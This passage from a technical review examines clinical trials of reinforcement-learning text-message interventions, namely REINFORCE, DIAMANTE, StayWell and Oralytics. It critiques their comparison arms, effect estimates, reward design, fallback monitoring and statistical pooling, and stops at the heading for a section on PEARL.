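Neither paper says whether any adverse events occurred. Dropout is a poor measure of whether the messages annoyed people, since interruptions in the walking data came mostly from changes of phone or phone number. The satisfaction survey asked whether people had received enough messages, not whether they had received too many. REINFORCE participants could stop the texts, but the results paper does not say how many did. According to the registry entry reproduced in trials.co's *Reinforcement Learning in Diabetes Mellitus Trial (REINFORCE)* (2020), the trial had no data monitoring committee, a group that can review accumulating results for signs of harm.

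### Whether either comparison isolates learning

Learning was not the only difference between the treatment and control arms of the walking trial. The treatment arm also received messages on most days instead of once a week, and its messages varied and told people how close they were to their goal. Any of these differences could have increased walking. It is better to compare the learned policy with the initial policy, since both used the same four options, but the initial policy always came first. Changes in weather or in people's fitness could therefore explain some of the difference between the two policies, which was also statistically unclear.

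REINFORCE compared learned texts with no adherence texts, so its 13.6-point difference includes any effect daily texts would have had without learning. In Piette and colleagues' simulation, random messages alone raised adherence from 57% to 67%, nearly half of the learning algorithm's gain. Real trials don't provide a reliable estimate of this effect to subtract. According to the review *Digital interventions in medication adherence*, only 10 of 18 trials of texts to people with cardiovascular disease found better adherence than usual care, and no study had directly compared tailored with generic texts for this purpose.

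Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of personalisation from that of generic messages. A positive result therefore doesn't show how much the learning helped. They left out a generic-message arm partly to test the largest effect the intervention might have. If the personalised messages had done no better than no messages, that would have been a strong argument against continuing.

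Brigham and Women's Hospital has since sponsored a follow-up trial at Boston Medical Center, described in CenterWatch's *Refinement and Adaption of Reinforcement Learning to Personalize Behavioral Messaging*. It compares texts chosen by a learning algorithm with untailored ones in 28 people with type 2 diabetes who were missing some of their medication. The trial ended in December 2025, and the registry record of March 2026 contains no results. The registry entry for REINFORCE also listed untailored texts for the control group, which did not receive them, so the new trial may again be comparing tailored texts with no texts. Even if the control group did receive untailored texts, two groups of 14 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in adherence only if it were about 32 points or more, assuming that adherence varies as much as it did in REINFORCE.

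A trial can isolate the effect of learning only if it has a comparison arm whose messages are just as frequent and varied but are chosen without learning. DIAMANTE's random-message arm, in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, is an example.

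## DIAMANTE: learned messages against random messages

DIAMANTE compared text messages chosen by a learning algorithm with messages drawn at random from the same collection. Participants had diabetes and symptoms of depression, and spent 24 weeks in a programme meant to get them walking more. Researchers from two University of California campuses recruited them in English and Spanish between January 2020 and June 2022, at public clinics in San Francisco and later also online. All participants installed an app that read their phone's step count.

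The team divided 195 people evenly among three arms:

- The *control* arm received one text a week asking about mood.
- The *random* arm received the mood text and up to two texts a day, one with feedback on the person's steps and one with encouragement to walk. A random draw set the type and time of each.
- The *adaptive* arm received the same kinds of text, but the algorithm chose the types and the time.

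### What the random arm adds

People in the random arm, like those in the adaptive arm, received feedback and encouragement on most days. The random arm therefore splits the adaptive arm's advantage over the control arm into two parts:

$$\text{adaptive} - \text{control} = (\text{random} - \text{control}) + (\text{adaptive} - \text{random})$$

The first part is the effect of being messaged, and the second is the effect of the algorithm's learning. REINFORCE had no random arm, so it could estimate only the two combined. PEARL, a later trial, uses the same kind of comparison with far more people.

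### How the algorithm chose the day's texts

Every morning the algorithm chose one of five feedback options, one of four motivational options and one of four periods of the day for each person, from 80 possible combinations. Both the feedback and motivational options included sending nothing. A feedback text might give yesterday's step count or tell the person that they had missed their goal. The motivational texts covered the benefits of walking (capability), confidence (motivation) or places and company for a walk (opportunity). Each category held 18 texts, and the algorithm chose the category but not the individual text.

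The reward was the number of steps in the coming day. Unlike the half-hour count in HeartSteps, a daily total does not increase when a text moves a walk from the evening to the afternoon. But the algorithm gets only one number a day, at most 168 per person, and has to estimate the effects of three choices at once.

The algorithm was a contextual bandit with Thompson sampling. Its context included recent steps, the time since each type of message was last sent, age, gender and depression score. The trial protocol, *mHealth app using machine learning to increase physical activity in diabetes* (Aguilera, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), describes training it on pooled records from all participants. Each new participant began with a period of random selection, but the published descriptions do not give the length of this "cold start". They also do not mention upper or lower limits on the probabilities,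 such as those in HeartSteps V2.

### Steps rose fastest in the adaptive arm

*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* covers 168 of the 195 people. The team fitted a straight line to each arm's daily steps over the 24 weeks. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Arm | People | Steps a day at the start | Change per day | Steps a day after 24 weeks |
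|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 55 | 3,197 | +3.61 | 3,803 |
| Random | 56 | 3,698 | +0.35 | 3,757 |
| Control | 57 | 3,480 | +0.81 | 3,616 |

The adaptive arm's daily step count rose by 606, or 19%, with a 95% interval of 2.45 to 4.78 steps for the increase each day. Its count grew faster than the random arm's by 3.26 steps per day (1.60 to 4.92) and faster than the control arm's by 2.80 (1.13 to 4.47). By the end of 24 weeks, the difference in growth between the adaptive and random arms amounts to about 550 steps a day, with an interval of roughly 270 to 830.

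The protocol's primary hypothesis was that steps would increase more in the adaptive arm than in either of the others, and in this analysis they did. The team also expected steps to increase more in the random arm than in the control arm, which received a weekly mood text. They increased slightly less, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

On these estimates, the whole benefit came from the algorithm's learning rather than from receiving messages. For that to be true, the algorithm would have to tell helpful texts from the rest. Some texts would also have to help a good deal and others be useless or harmful, so that a random mix had almost no effect on average.

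### What the algorithm sent more often

The table shows how often each arm received each option.

| Option | Random | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 19.5% | 6.0% |
| Whether the person reached the goal | 19.9% | 20.8% |
| Yesterday's steps | 20.5% | 28.1% |
| Walked more or less | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Yesterday's steps with a comment | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| No motivational text | 24.3% | 9.3% |
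| Capability | 24.8% | 37.2% |
| Motivation | 25.6% | 19.3% |
| Opportunity | 25.2% | 34.2% |

The researchers interpreted these differences as a sign that the adaptive arm received more relevant messages, but this inference is weak. Because the algorithm pooled data across participants, if the first few happened to respond well to capability texts, it could have favored those texts for everyone who came later. The percentages would then differ sharply from the random arm's even if all the texts worked equally well. A resampling test like the one for HeartSteps could check for this.

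The overall mix also seems too similar to the random one to explain the result alone. On an average day, the algorithm's mix differed from the random mix in about 21% of motivational choices and 14% of feedback choices. The adaptive arm's advantage in growth averaged about 270 steps a day over the trial. If the mix alone produced this advantage, each changed choice would have had to add about 770 steps, more than a fifth of a typical day's walking. The rest could have come from better matching of texts to people, better timing or walking habits that built up over weeks, and some of it could be chance.

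The arms also differed in the number of texts, with the percentages implying about 310 per person in the adaptive arm and 262 in the random arm. The extra texts are unlikely to explain the difference in results, since 262 texts had no visible benefit over none. A stricter design would send each person in a comparison arm the sequence of texts that the algorithm had chosen for someone else. Both arms would then receive the same number and mix of texts, and would differ only in whether the texts had been chosen for the person receiving them.

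### Different slopes, similar endpoints

After 24 weeks, the fitted line for the adaptive arm was only 46 steps a day above the line for the random arm. It had started about 500 steps a day lower and didn't cross the random arm's line until around day 154. Averaged over the whole trial, it was about 230 steps a day below the random arm's line.

A gap of 500 steps at the start can easily arise by chance when people differ as much as these participants did. If the adaptive arm contained more people who usually walk little, comparing the changes in steps is the right approach. But if its members happened to join during an unusually inactive few weeks, their steps would have risen again anyway. The raw averages on the first day give some reason for concern: 2,277 steps in the adaptive arm, 3,471 in the random arm and 3,701 in the control arm. One unusual day can hardly change the slope of a line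 fitted to 168 days, though a slow first month could. Step counts from the few weeks before the texts began would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

The straight line also doesn't show when the improvement happened. If the algorithm was learning, the adaptive and random arms should start out alike and then separate, and the pooling should let people who enrolled late benefit sooner than those who enrolled early. The published results don't include either comparison or show whether the effect had begun to fade by the last weeks.

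### How much of the difference could be ordinary variation

People's usual step counts varied with a standard deviation of more than 2,200 steps, about four times the advantage of learned texts over random ones. The model accounts for this by giving each person their own starting level, but it doesn't give them their own trend. Over six months, one person may start a job that keeps them on their feet and another may injure a knee, regardless of the texts they receive. With only about 55 people in each arm, a few such changes can shift an arm's average slope, so leaving out individual trends makes the interval too narrow.

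By a rough calculation, if individual trends varied with a standard deviation of 1,000 steps a day over the 24 weeks, the interval for the advantage over random texts would widen from 270–830 to about 80–1,010. It would include zero if the standard deviation were above about 1,270. The paper does not report this variation, so the result deserves less confidence than its very small p-values suggest.

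The trial was also smaller than planned. Aguilera and colleagues had wanted 276 participants, enough to detect an assumed gain of 1,250 steps. The analysis included only 168, and the estimated advantage was less than half the assumed gain. As in REINFORCE, the estimate is therefore likely to be too high.

### The pandemic, missing days and exclusions

The DIAMANTE team had recruited 15 people in four weeks when the pandemic stopped work in the clinics, according to *Diabetes and Depression Text Messaging Intervention (DIAMANTE)*, Aguilera and Lyles's (2022) report to the funder. Staff moved enrolment to phone and video calls, then advertised on Facebook, Google and Craigslist. Online recruitment brought in 105 of the 168 people in the analysis.

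The pandemic probably did not favour one arm. The software allocated people in blocks of three within each language, one to each arm, so lockdowns and reopenings affected all three arms at nearly the same points in the trial. But they probably made individual trends vary more, and the model leaves out that variation. They may also have made the algorithm's predictions less accurate, because a text about visiting a local park could work differently during a lockdown than a year later.

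Step data were missing on an average of 14 days in the adaptive arm, 20 in the random arm and 26 in the control arm, mostly because the app was not open. The difference between the adaptive and random arms could be due to chance. A harder problem is that a phone counts steps only while someone carries it, and the team deliberately gave no instructions about carrying it. A person who receives feedback such as "Yesterday, you walked 900 steps" after a long walk may start taking the phone along. The count would then rise without any extra walking, and the algorithm would record the text as a success. The adaptive arm received feedback on 94% of days, compared with about 80% in the random arm.

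The analysis left out 27 people. Thirteen never installed the app or deleted it immediately, nine had no step data or fewer than 28 days of it, and five had implausibly high step counts on more than a quarter of their days. Because of these exclusions, the result applies to people who kept the app running. The analysis planned in the protocol was *intention-to-treat*, which keeps people in their assigned arm whatever they do, although it too required a month of data. The software assigned similar numbers of people to each arm, so each arm must have lost roughly eight to ten.

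### Most of the difference came from the clinics

The team had planned to analyze people from the clinics and people recruited online separately. Among the 63 from the clinics, daily step counts in the adaptive arm rose by 6.0 each day, or about 31% over the trial, significantly faster than in the other arms. Among the 105 recruited online, they rose by 2.3 each day, or 12%, not significantly faster than with random texts or the weekly mood text.

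The abstract describes the increase as persisting in both groups. That is true of the adaptive arm's own steps, but the advantage over random texts was clear only among the clinic patients, who numbered about 21 per arm. The researchers suggest that these patients had less access to such programmes, or that the texts suited them better because the team had designed them with similar patients. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance, and the paper reports no direct test of it.

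### Depression, blood sugar and a larger trial

The protocol listed depression scores and HbA1c as secondary outcomes, but the main results paper reports neither. The team had planned to take HbA1c from the clinics' medical records, which may have been hard for people recruited online across the country. *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention* (Leng, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2025) analysed another secondary outcome, patients' ratings of communication with their doctors, and found no significant difference between the arms among the 156 people who completed both surveys. The evidence that learning helped in DIAMANTE therefore comes from step counts.

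Members of the same team then ran StayWell, a 60-day mental-health texting programme, with 1,121 participants in adaptive, random and control arms. Depression symptoms fell by 25% and anxiety symptoms by 24%, but the three arms did not differ significantly (Figueroa, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Personalizing digital mental health*).

StayWell's random arm also suggests why learning may have added so little. Because a daily random draw determined which type of tip, if any, a person received, Figueroa and colleagues could estimate each type's effect on mood three hours later. Across 373 people, none of the six types raised mood by more than 0.06 points on a nine-point scale, and no effect was distinguishable from zero. If these estimates are right, always sending the best type would have raised mood by only about 0.03 points more than choosing at random. An algorithm could gain more by matching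 tips to circumstances. Morning tips of two types seemed to help people in poorer health, but the researchers tested many combinations, so this needs confirmation.

StayWell makes it harder to assume that an algorithm will outperform random choice whenever a team has a varied set of messages. It is not a direct replication of DIAMANTE, though, since it targeted mood over two months and DIAMANTE targeted walking over nearly six.

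### Silence, repetition and fatigue

The algorithm could choose to send no message, but it rarely did. If it chose feedback and motivational texts independently, a person in the adaptive arm would have had about one day in 24 weeks with neither, compared with about eight in the random arm.

The reward gave the algorithm little reason to withhold texts, and the descriptions of DIAMANTE mention no penalty for each text like the one in HeartSteps V2. The algorithm considered how long ago it had sent each type of text, so it could rotate the types if people tired of one, but because it was a bandit, it could not plan rest days.

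An algorithm that can change only the content and timing of texts can do little to reduce burden, because someone who wants fewer texts would still receive two a day. DIAMANTE could in principle send fewer, and its limit of two texts a day kept the total below 336. In practice, the adaptive arm came close to that limit.

Learning also increased repetition. The capability category had 18 texts, so each person would have received a typical one about 3.5 times in the adaptive arm, compared with 2.3 times in the random arm. It is unknown whether anyone minded. Before the trial, the team tested the texts and the app in three rounds with ten patients each, asking which messages they liked and how burdensome the study seemed. The protocol planned open-ended questions about the app after six months. But the main results paper contains no comments from participants on repetition, relevance or fatigue,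 and the researchers acknowledge that they do not know whether people read the texts.

Participants could stop the messages by replying "STOP" or "PARAR", but the paper's text does not report how many did. The protocol also included a safety check outside the algorithm for a group with depression. The system alerted staff when a reply contained words such as "suicide" or "gun", so they could phone the person and refer them to urgent care.

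The algorithm did not control every message. When the app stopped sending step data, the system texted the person every day asking them to reopen it, and staff phoned if the data had not resumed after three more days. Someone who had closed the app because they were tired of it would therefore have heard from the study more often.

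## Oralytics: running and monitoring a learning algorithm without mid-trial changes

In HeartSteps V2, the team changed the sending rule for a few users partway through, so later analysts had to choose between two versions of the algorithm. The designers of Oralytics, an app that prompts people to brush their teeth, wanted to avoid such changes. Their algorithm had to run for ten months without anyone adjusting it, even on days when the software around it failed.

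*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the Oralytics trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. It enrolled 79 adults from dental clinics of the University of California, Los Angeles. Each person took part for 70 days, using an electric toothbrush that recorded every session. The algorithm decided twice a day whether to send a prompt, or 140 decisions per person. A random draw set the content of each prompt: a gift for the participant, a gift for their favourite charity, or a third type that offered questions and answers in the morning and feedback on recent brushing in the evening. The trial had no comparison arm, because everyone received prompts from the learning algorithm.

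The outcome was a brushing-quality score in seconds. The American Dental Association recommends brushing for two minutes twice a day. Among the 72 people with usable data, the score was zero at 48% of decision times and averaged 131 seconds at the others. Prompts could therefore help most by getting people to brush when they would otherwise have skipped it.

The app is meant for marginalised people at risk of dental disease, but the entry criteria excluded some of them. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants needed a smartphone with a data plan and Wi-Fi at home. People whose living situation was too erratic for regular data collection could not take part.

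### A registered protocol and little data per person

The US National Institutes of Health funded the trial and requires such trials to register in advance. The algorithm was part of the registered intervention. If the team had changed it midway, other scientists could not have known exactly what participants received, and could not have repeated the trial. The designers therefore wanted the algorithm to be *autonomous*, meaning it should need as few unplanned changes as possible. They tested an early version on ten people in spring 2023, according to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), and settled the final design before the main trial.

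Their other constraint was that each person supplies little data. One participant's score varied from session to session with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* that participants received an average of 48 prompts each, at 34% of decision times. With 48 sessions after a prompt and 92 without one, the standard error of the estimated effect for one person would be 62 × √(1/48 + 1/92), or about 11 seconds. A prompt would have to add about 31 seconds for its effect to be reliably detectable in one person's data. Combining 72 people reduces the standard error to about 1.3 seconds, if their data are independent.

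### One policy for everybody

Oralytics therefore uses *full pooling*: the algorithm learns one set of coefficients from all participants and applies it to each of them. IntelligentPooling and MiWaves, by contrast, let the coefficients differ between people. Two Oralytics participants in the same state have the same chance of receiving a prompt, however differently they have responded so far. The state has four features:

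- whether it is morning or evening
- the person's average brushing score over the past week
- the share of decision times in the past week at which they received a prompt
- whether they opened the app the day before

Both weekly averages give more weight to recent sessions, so that the oldest of the 14 counts about 38% as much as the newest.

The reward model is a Bayesian linear regression with action centring, as in HeartSteps V2. The starting distribution gives prompts an expected effect of zero, plus 53 seconds (standard deviation 56) if the person opened the app the day before. Every Sunday morning the algorithm updates this distribution with all the data so far. About five people joined every two weeks, so the algorithm relied almost entirely on the starting distribution for the first participants but had months of other people's data to draw on for the last.

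After the trial, Trella and colleagues tested the decision to pool. They built a model of each of the 72 participants and reran the trial in simulation, 500 times with full pooling and 500 times with a separate algorithm for each person. The average score was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 without. The 25th percentile, which shows how people who brush poorly fare, was 43.0 seconds either way.

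The team concludes that pooling was worth it, but a third of a second is a tiny advantage. The simulation also leaves out the people whom pooling would serve worst, because the designers considered it nonsensical that a prompt could make someone brush less. The result does support the more modest conclusion that personal policies offer little when each has only 140 noisy sessions to learn from.

### Why the sending probability follows a smooth curve

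Ordinary Thompson sampling considers only whether a possible effect is above or below zero. Oralytics replaces this yes-or-no test with a curve:

$$\pi = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(f(s)^{\top}\beta)\big], \qquad \rho(x) = 0.2 + \frac{0.6}{\big(1 + c\,e^{-bx}\big)^{k}}$$

Here *f*(*s*)ᵀβ is the effect of a prompt in state *s*, and the expectation averages the curve over the algorithm's distribution for β. The constants *b*, *c* and *k* set the curve's shape. The probability is near 0.2 for large negative effects and near 0.8 for large positive ones, so the curve keeps it within the limits that HeartSteps V2 imposes by clipping.

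The curve is meant to make the trial replicable. Suppose two teams run the same trial and prompts have no effect. By chance, one team's estimate of the effect is slightly above zero and the other's is slightly below. An epsilon-greedy rule that chooses the better-looking action 80% of the time would prompt people at 80% of decision times in one trial and 20% in the other. A negligible difference in the data would give the two groups of participants very different experiences.

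Ordinary Thompson sampling reacts more gradually while the algorithm is uncertain, but it has the same problem in the long run. The table uses an invented curve with *b* = 0.2, *c* = 5 and *k* = 1. In each row, one trial's estimate is one standard error above zero and the other's is one standard error below. Each row has 16 times as much data as the row above it.

| Standard error in seconds | Thompson sampling with limits | Smooth curve |
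|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.40 and 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.30 and 0.30 |

More data never bring the two Thompson sampling trials together. Under the smooth curve, both approach 0.30, the value of the curve at zero.

The drawback is that the algorithm sends fewer prompts when the benefit is small but certain. On this curve, a prompt that definitely adds 2 seconds is sent with probability 0.34, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling would send it with probability 0.8, the upper limit. The person loses less than one second per session on average. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) compares epsilon-greedy with softmax, another smooth rule, in simulated Oralytics trials and finds similar average rewards. But with epsilon-greedy, whether a repeated trial leads to the same conclusions can depend on features of the participants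 and setting that the team does not know in advance.

### A reward that charges for prompts

To discourage prompts that may weaken later ones, HeartSteps V2 raises the threshold for sending. Oralytics instead subtracts a cost from the reward itself. The formula appears in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*:

$$R = Q - C, \qquad C = \begin{cases} \xi_1\,\mathbb{I}[\bar{B} > b]\,\mathbb{I}[\bar{A} > a_1] + \xi_2\,\mathbb{I}[\bar{A} > a_2] & \text{if the app sends a prompt} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

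*Q* is the brushing score, *B̄* the past week's average score and *Ā* the past week's share of decision times with a prompt. The symbol 𝕀 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. The weight ξ₁ is the charge for prompting someone who already brushes well and has had a fair number of prompts. The weight ξ₂ applies to anyone who has recently had a great many. (The threshold *b* here is unrelated to the *b* in the smooth curve.)

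In an example with invented values, ξ₁ is 25 seconds, ξ₂ is 40 seconds, the brushing threshold is 90 seconds, and the prompt thresholds are 40% and 70%. A prompt adds 12 seconds to the next session in every case.

| Average brushing | Recent prompts | Cost in seconds | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 45% | 25 | −13 |
| 28 seconds | 45% | 0 | +12 |
| 28 seconds | 80% | 40 | −28 |
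| 100 seconds | 80% | 65 | −53 |

In the first row, the person would brush for 100 seconds without a prompt and 112 with one. The reward is 100 without the prompt and 112 − 25 = 87 with it, so the algorithm learns to send the prompt less often even though it improves tonight's brushing. If the algorithm's estimates of these effects were exact, the probability of sending this person a prompt would be 0.21 on the curve from the previous example. For someone in the second row, who gains the same 12 seconds, it would be 0.61.

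The algorithm cannot learn the cost as precisely as the table suggests. The cost jumps when a person crosses a threshold, but the reward model is linear, so its predictions change only gradually as brushing or recent prompts increase. The model also has no term for the combination of good brushing and many prompts, which triggers the penalty ξ₁. It therefore assigns some of the cost to people just below the thresholds, including poor brushers who have had many prompts.

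The right values of ξ₁ and ξ₂ weren't known in advance, so the designers tuned them in simulation. They gave the algorithm different pairs of weights, let it learn from the penalised reward, and compared how well the simulated people brushed. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) stresses that this comparison uses the original brushing score, without the penalty. Otherwise a weight of zero would have an unfair advantage, because it subtracts nothing.

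In such a simulation, a penalty on prompts can improve brushing only if the simulated people tire of being prompted too often. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* reports that the data for the design came from an earlier study that tracked 32 people's brushing for 28 days. That is too little data to establish how quickly people tire of prompts, so the weights depend heavily on the designers' assumptions.

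The designers decided against an algorithm that considers the future effects of each decision because they had too little data for it. They also worried that an algorithm that took too long to update might not be ready for the next decision.

### What happens when data or software fail

An autonomous algorithm needs instructions for its own breakdowns. The Oralytics team wrote three *fallback methods* before the trial:

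- If the phone cannot get a new schedule of prompts, the app follows the last one it stored.
- If the algorithm cannot build a schedule from a person's data, it sets every sending probability to 0.5.
- If some of the data are missing or malformed, the algorithm stores them but does not learn from them.

The stored schedule exists because the algorithm draws a schedule for the next 70 days every morning. It uses the person's actual state for the current day. For the rest of the schedule's first two weeks, it assumes that their brushing stays the same and that they do not open the app. For later days, it schedules prompts with a fixed probability of 0.5.

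This protects participants from server failures, but it also means that the people who seem least interested get more prompts. The phone collects the new schedule only when the person opens the app, so someone who ignores the app for more than two weeks starts to receive prompts at half of all decision times, compared with about a third for the average participant. The algorithm then no longer influences how many prompts that person gets.

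Automated checks run alongside the fallbacks and sort problems by severity.

| Grade | What it means | Examples from Oralytics |
|---|---|---|
| Red | The problem affects participants or ruins data | Seven days with no prompts, or with a prompt at every decision time; data not saved |
| Yellow | The algorithm cannot learn or choose properly | Toothbrush data missing or malformed; weekly update failed |
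| Green | Someone must record the problem for later analysis | A restart, with its time and the people affected |

A fallback can turn a red problem into a yellow one because the participant still receives a reasonable schedule while engineers look for the fault. When a check found a problem, the system emailed the algorithm's developers. Trial staff also looked every day at a dashboard that showed how many messages the system had scheduled for each participant.

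The Oralytics team ran short of time before the launch, so staff looked for red problems by hand. Some of these checks can raise false alarms. For example, a person whose sending probability stayed at 0.2 would have a 4% chance of getting no prompts for a week even if the system worked correctly. Staff found no one with an unreasonable number of prompts.

### Incidents in the live trial

Trella and colleagues list seven incidents in which a fallback took over.

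| Problem | When | People affected | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's server was down | 16–17 November and 24–25 January | 23 and 24 | Followed the stored schedules |
| The algorithm could not read its own database | 30 October, 17 November and 21 February | 1, 1 and 5 | Sent prompts with probability 0.5 |
| App-use data did not arrive or were unusable | 25–30 November and 15–16 December | 1 and 1 | Left the data out of the updates |

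If every listed day affected both of a person's decision times, stored schedules covered 188 decisions, random schedules covered 14, and the algorithm left out 16 observations. Together these equal about 2% of the trial's 11,060 planned decisions. The November data failure occurred because, as enrolment grew, the algorithm requested data so often that the other software began to ignore the requests. Engineers made the requests more efficient. They had not found the cause of the database failures when they wrote up the trial.

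These repairs changed the software but not the rule for learning or sending prompts, so the trial largely kept to its registered design. That alone probably made the fallbacks worth the effort. On the two days of the November outage, nearly everyone then in the trial depended on the schedule stored on their phone.

Problems not on this list were larger. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few participants had prompts scheduled. The algorithm had worked correctly, but another program had not waited for its output and had sent some people blank schedules. Engineers fixed this on the next business day. An engineering fault also caused data from seven people, 9% of the trial, to be saved incorrectly, so the data could not be analysed. Gullapalli and colleagues exclude ten people because faulty synchronisation led to messages outside their 70 days in the trial. The monitoring guidelines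 list failing to notice that someone has left a trial as a cause of red problems.

None of these accounts describes harm to a participant. The failures probably resulted in badly chosen prompts about toothbrushing, missing prompts, or unwelcome prompts after the trial had ended. But the main text of the 2026 monitoring paper by Trella and colleagues focuses on software and data, and contains no count of complaints or adverse events. It supports the claim that the fallbacks kept prompts coming, and offers little evidence on how participants experienced the failures.

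The MiWaves team learned from Oralytics and automated its red checks. The system sent an email if, for instance, more than 80% of active participants received a message at the same decision time. The server ran out of memory twice, crashing the algorithm and its database, and the team then added a memory alarm. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants without passing the change to the algorithm, and for up to a day some people received decisions meant for others. The team graded this incident yellow. The consequences were slight for supportive messages about cannabis, but the same mix-up would be serious if an algorithm chose drug doses.

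Both systems look for technical faults. The 2026 paper explicitly excludes poor starting assumptions, changes in the population and slow learning from its definition of a yellow problem. An algorithm that runs as programmed but learns the wrong thing therefore triggers no alarm.

### Prompts that arrived after brushing

A fault of this kind affected the timing of prompts. Before the trial, participants gave their usual morning and evening brushing times for weekdays and weekends, and the app used these times for all 70 days. Gullapalli and colleagues examined 1,808 half-days in which a person both received a prompt and brushed. In 47.6% of them, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. Accounts of the intended timing differ. Trella and colleagues report that prompts went out an hour before the stated time, while Gullapalli and colleagues report that they went out at that time.

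Some people had misjudged their habits, others' routines drifted over the weeks, and some had no stable routine. The scheduled time fell within the two hours before brushing in only 33% of the half-days when a person brushed.

A prompt that arrives after brushing can't improve that session. If nearly half of prompts come too late, the average effect in the algorithm's data may be little more than half the effect of a well-timed prompt. The algorithm could then learn to send fewer prompts when the remedy was to send them earlier, which it had no way to do. Even if someone had noticed the mistake during the trial, correcting the timing would have meant changing the registered intervention, and the rule that kept the trial replicable would have prevented that.

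### What the algorithm learned

To find out whether the algorithm had learned anything, Trella and colleagues applied the resampling test that Ghosh and colleagues developed for HeartSteps to 16 states, with 500 simulated trials for each. They highlight three:

| State | Forecast in the real trial | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, poor brushing, prompts at 20% of recent decision times, app not opened | Prompts help | Unlikely |
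| Morning, good brushing, prompts at 45%, app opened | Prompts do not help | Unlikely |
| Morning, poor brushing, prompts at 45%, app not opened | Prompts increasingly seem to help | Yes |

The first two results reverse the order the algorithm assumed at the start. Its starting distribution implies a 50% chance that a prompt raises the reward in the first state and an 82% chance in the second, mainly because the person in the second state had opened the app. The reversed order makes sense, since people who already brush well have less to gain.

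However, the forecast reward already has the penalty for prompting subtracted, so a negative forecast does not prove that prompts failed to improve brushing. Mistimed prompts may also have contributed to negative forecasts, if regular morning brushers had often finished before the prompt arrived. Since all participants shared one policy, the test can show that the algorithm distinguished between states but not that it adapted to individuals.

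The trial's papers available by October 2026 report no results for tooth decay or gum disease, so it is unknown whether Oralytics improved dental health. Trella's team left the planned primary analysis of brushing to a separate publication.

A randomised trial is under way with the comparison group that this one lacked. *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry, lists a planned enrolment of 230 people and an end date of September 2027. According to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, reinforcement learning adjusts the timing, frequency and content of prompts, and the main outcome is the change in how well people keep to the recommended brushing over 19 weeks.

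The system that Gullapalli and colleagues describe for this trial is simpler. It sends a prompt at each decision time with a fixed probability of 0.5 and learns only when to deliver it. For each person, a Bayesian regression predicts the next brushing time and its uncertainty, and the app schedules the prompt earlier when the prediction is less certain:

$$I = \hat{\mu} - \alpha\hat{\sigma}$$

If the predicted time is 8 am and α is 1, the app schedules the prompt for 7 am when the standard deviation is one hour and for 6 am when it is two hours.

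Among the first 20 people to finish, the learned time fell within the three hours before brushing in 59% of the half-days when they brushed, compared with 49% for the times they had stated themselves. The method showed no clear advantage with a one-hour window, and it can do worse than people's own estimates when their habits are very irregular. These figures measure timing and do not yet show that anyone brushed better. The control group uses the toothbrush and app without coaching, so a difference between the groups would include the effect of receiving any prompts at all, as in REINFORCE.

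### Why pooling complicates the statistics

Full pooling complicates the analysis of the trial because it makes one participant's data depend on another's. Standard methods for repeated measurements allow one person's sessions to depend on each other but assume that different people's data are independent. In Oralytics, if the first ten participants happen to brush well after prompts, the Sunday updates raise the probability of sending prompts to everyone who comes later, which might change how they brush.

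Ordinary standard errors miss this source of variation. They judge how much a result would change in a repeated trial from how much people differ within the one trial that took place. But everyone in that trial was subject to the same sequence of policies, and a repetition would produce another sequence. If the shared policy gives any two people's results a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average over *N* people is

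$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big[1 + (N-1)\,r\big]$$

With 72 people and a correlation of only 0.02, the variance is 2.4 times as large as the usual formula gives, and the standard error is 1.6 times as large. A 95% confidence interval based on the usual formula would contain the true value about 79% of the time. Adding participants does not help if the correlation stays the same, because the second term grows with *N*. The problem is most serious for results that depend directly on the policy, such as average brushing under the algorithm. It also affects trials with partial pooling, such as MiWaves.

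Zhang, Janson and Murphy propose a correction in *Statistical inference after adaptive sampling for longitudinal data* (2022). The usual *sandwich estimator* calculates the variance from each person's direct contribution to the result. Their *adaptive sandwich estimator* adds an indirect contribution, which allows for the way each person's data changed the treatment of others. In outline, the error in an estimate θ̂ becomes

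$$\hat{\theta} - \theta \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\psi_i + M\varphi_i\big)$$

where ψᵢ is person *i*'s direct contribution, φᵢ is the amount by which their data moved the algorithm's coefficients, and *M* describes how much the estimate moves when those coefficients change. The ordinary method leaves out *M*φᵢ.

To calculate *M*, analysts need the exact learning rule and a record of every update and sending probability. An unplanned change to the algorithm or an unrecorded failure would make that calculation wrong, so a restart counts as a green problem until someone documents it. The sending probability also has to change smoothly with the coefficients. If it could jump from 0.2 to 0.8, a tiny change in one person's data could change everyone else's treatment, and no single value of *M* would describe the effect.

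## PEARL: 13,463 Fitbit users and an effect that shrank

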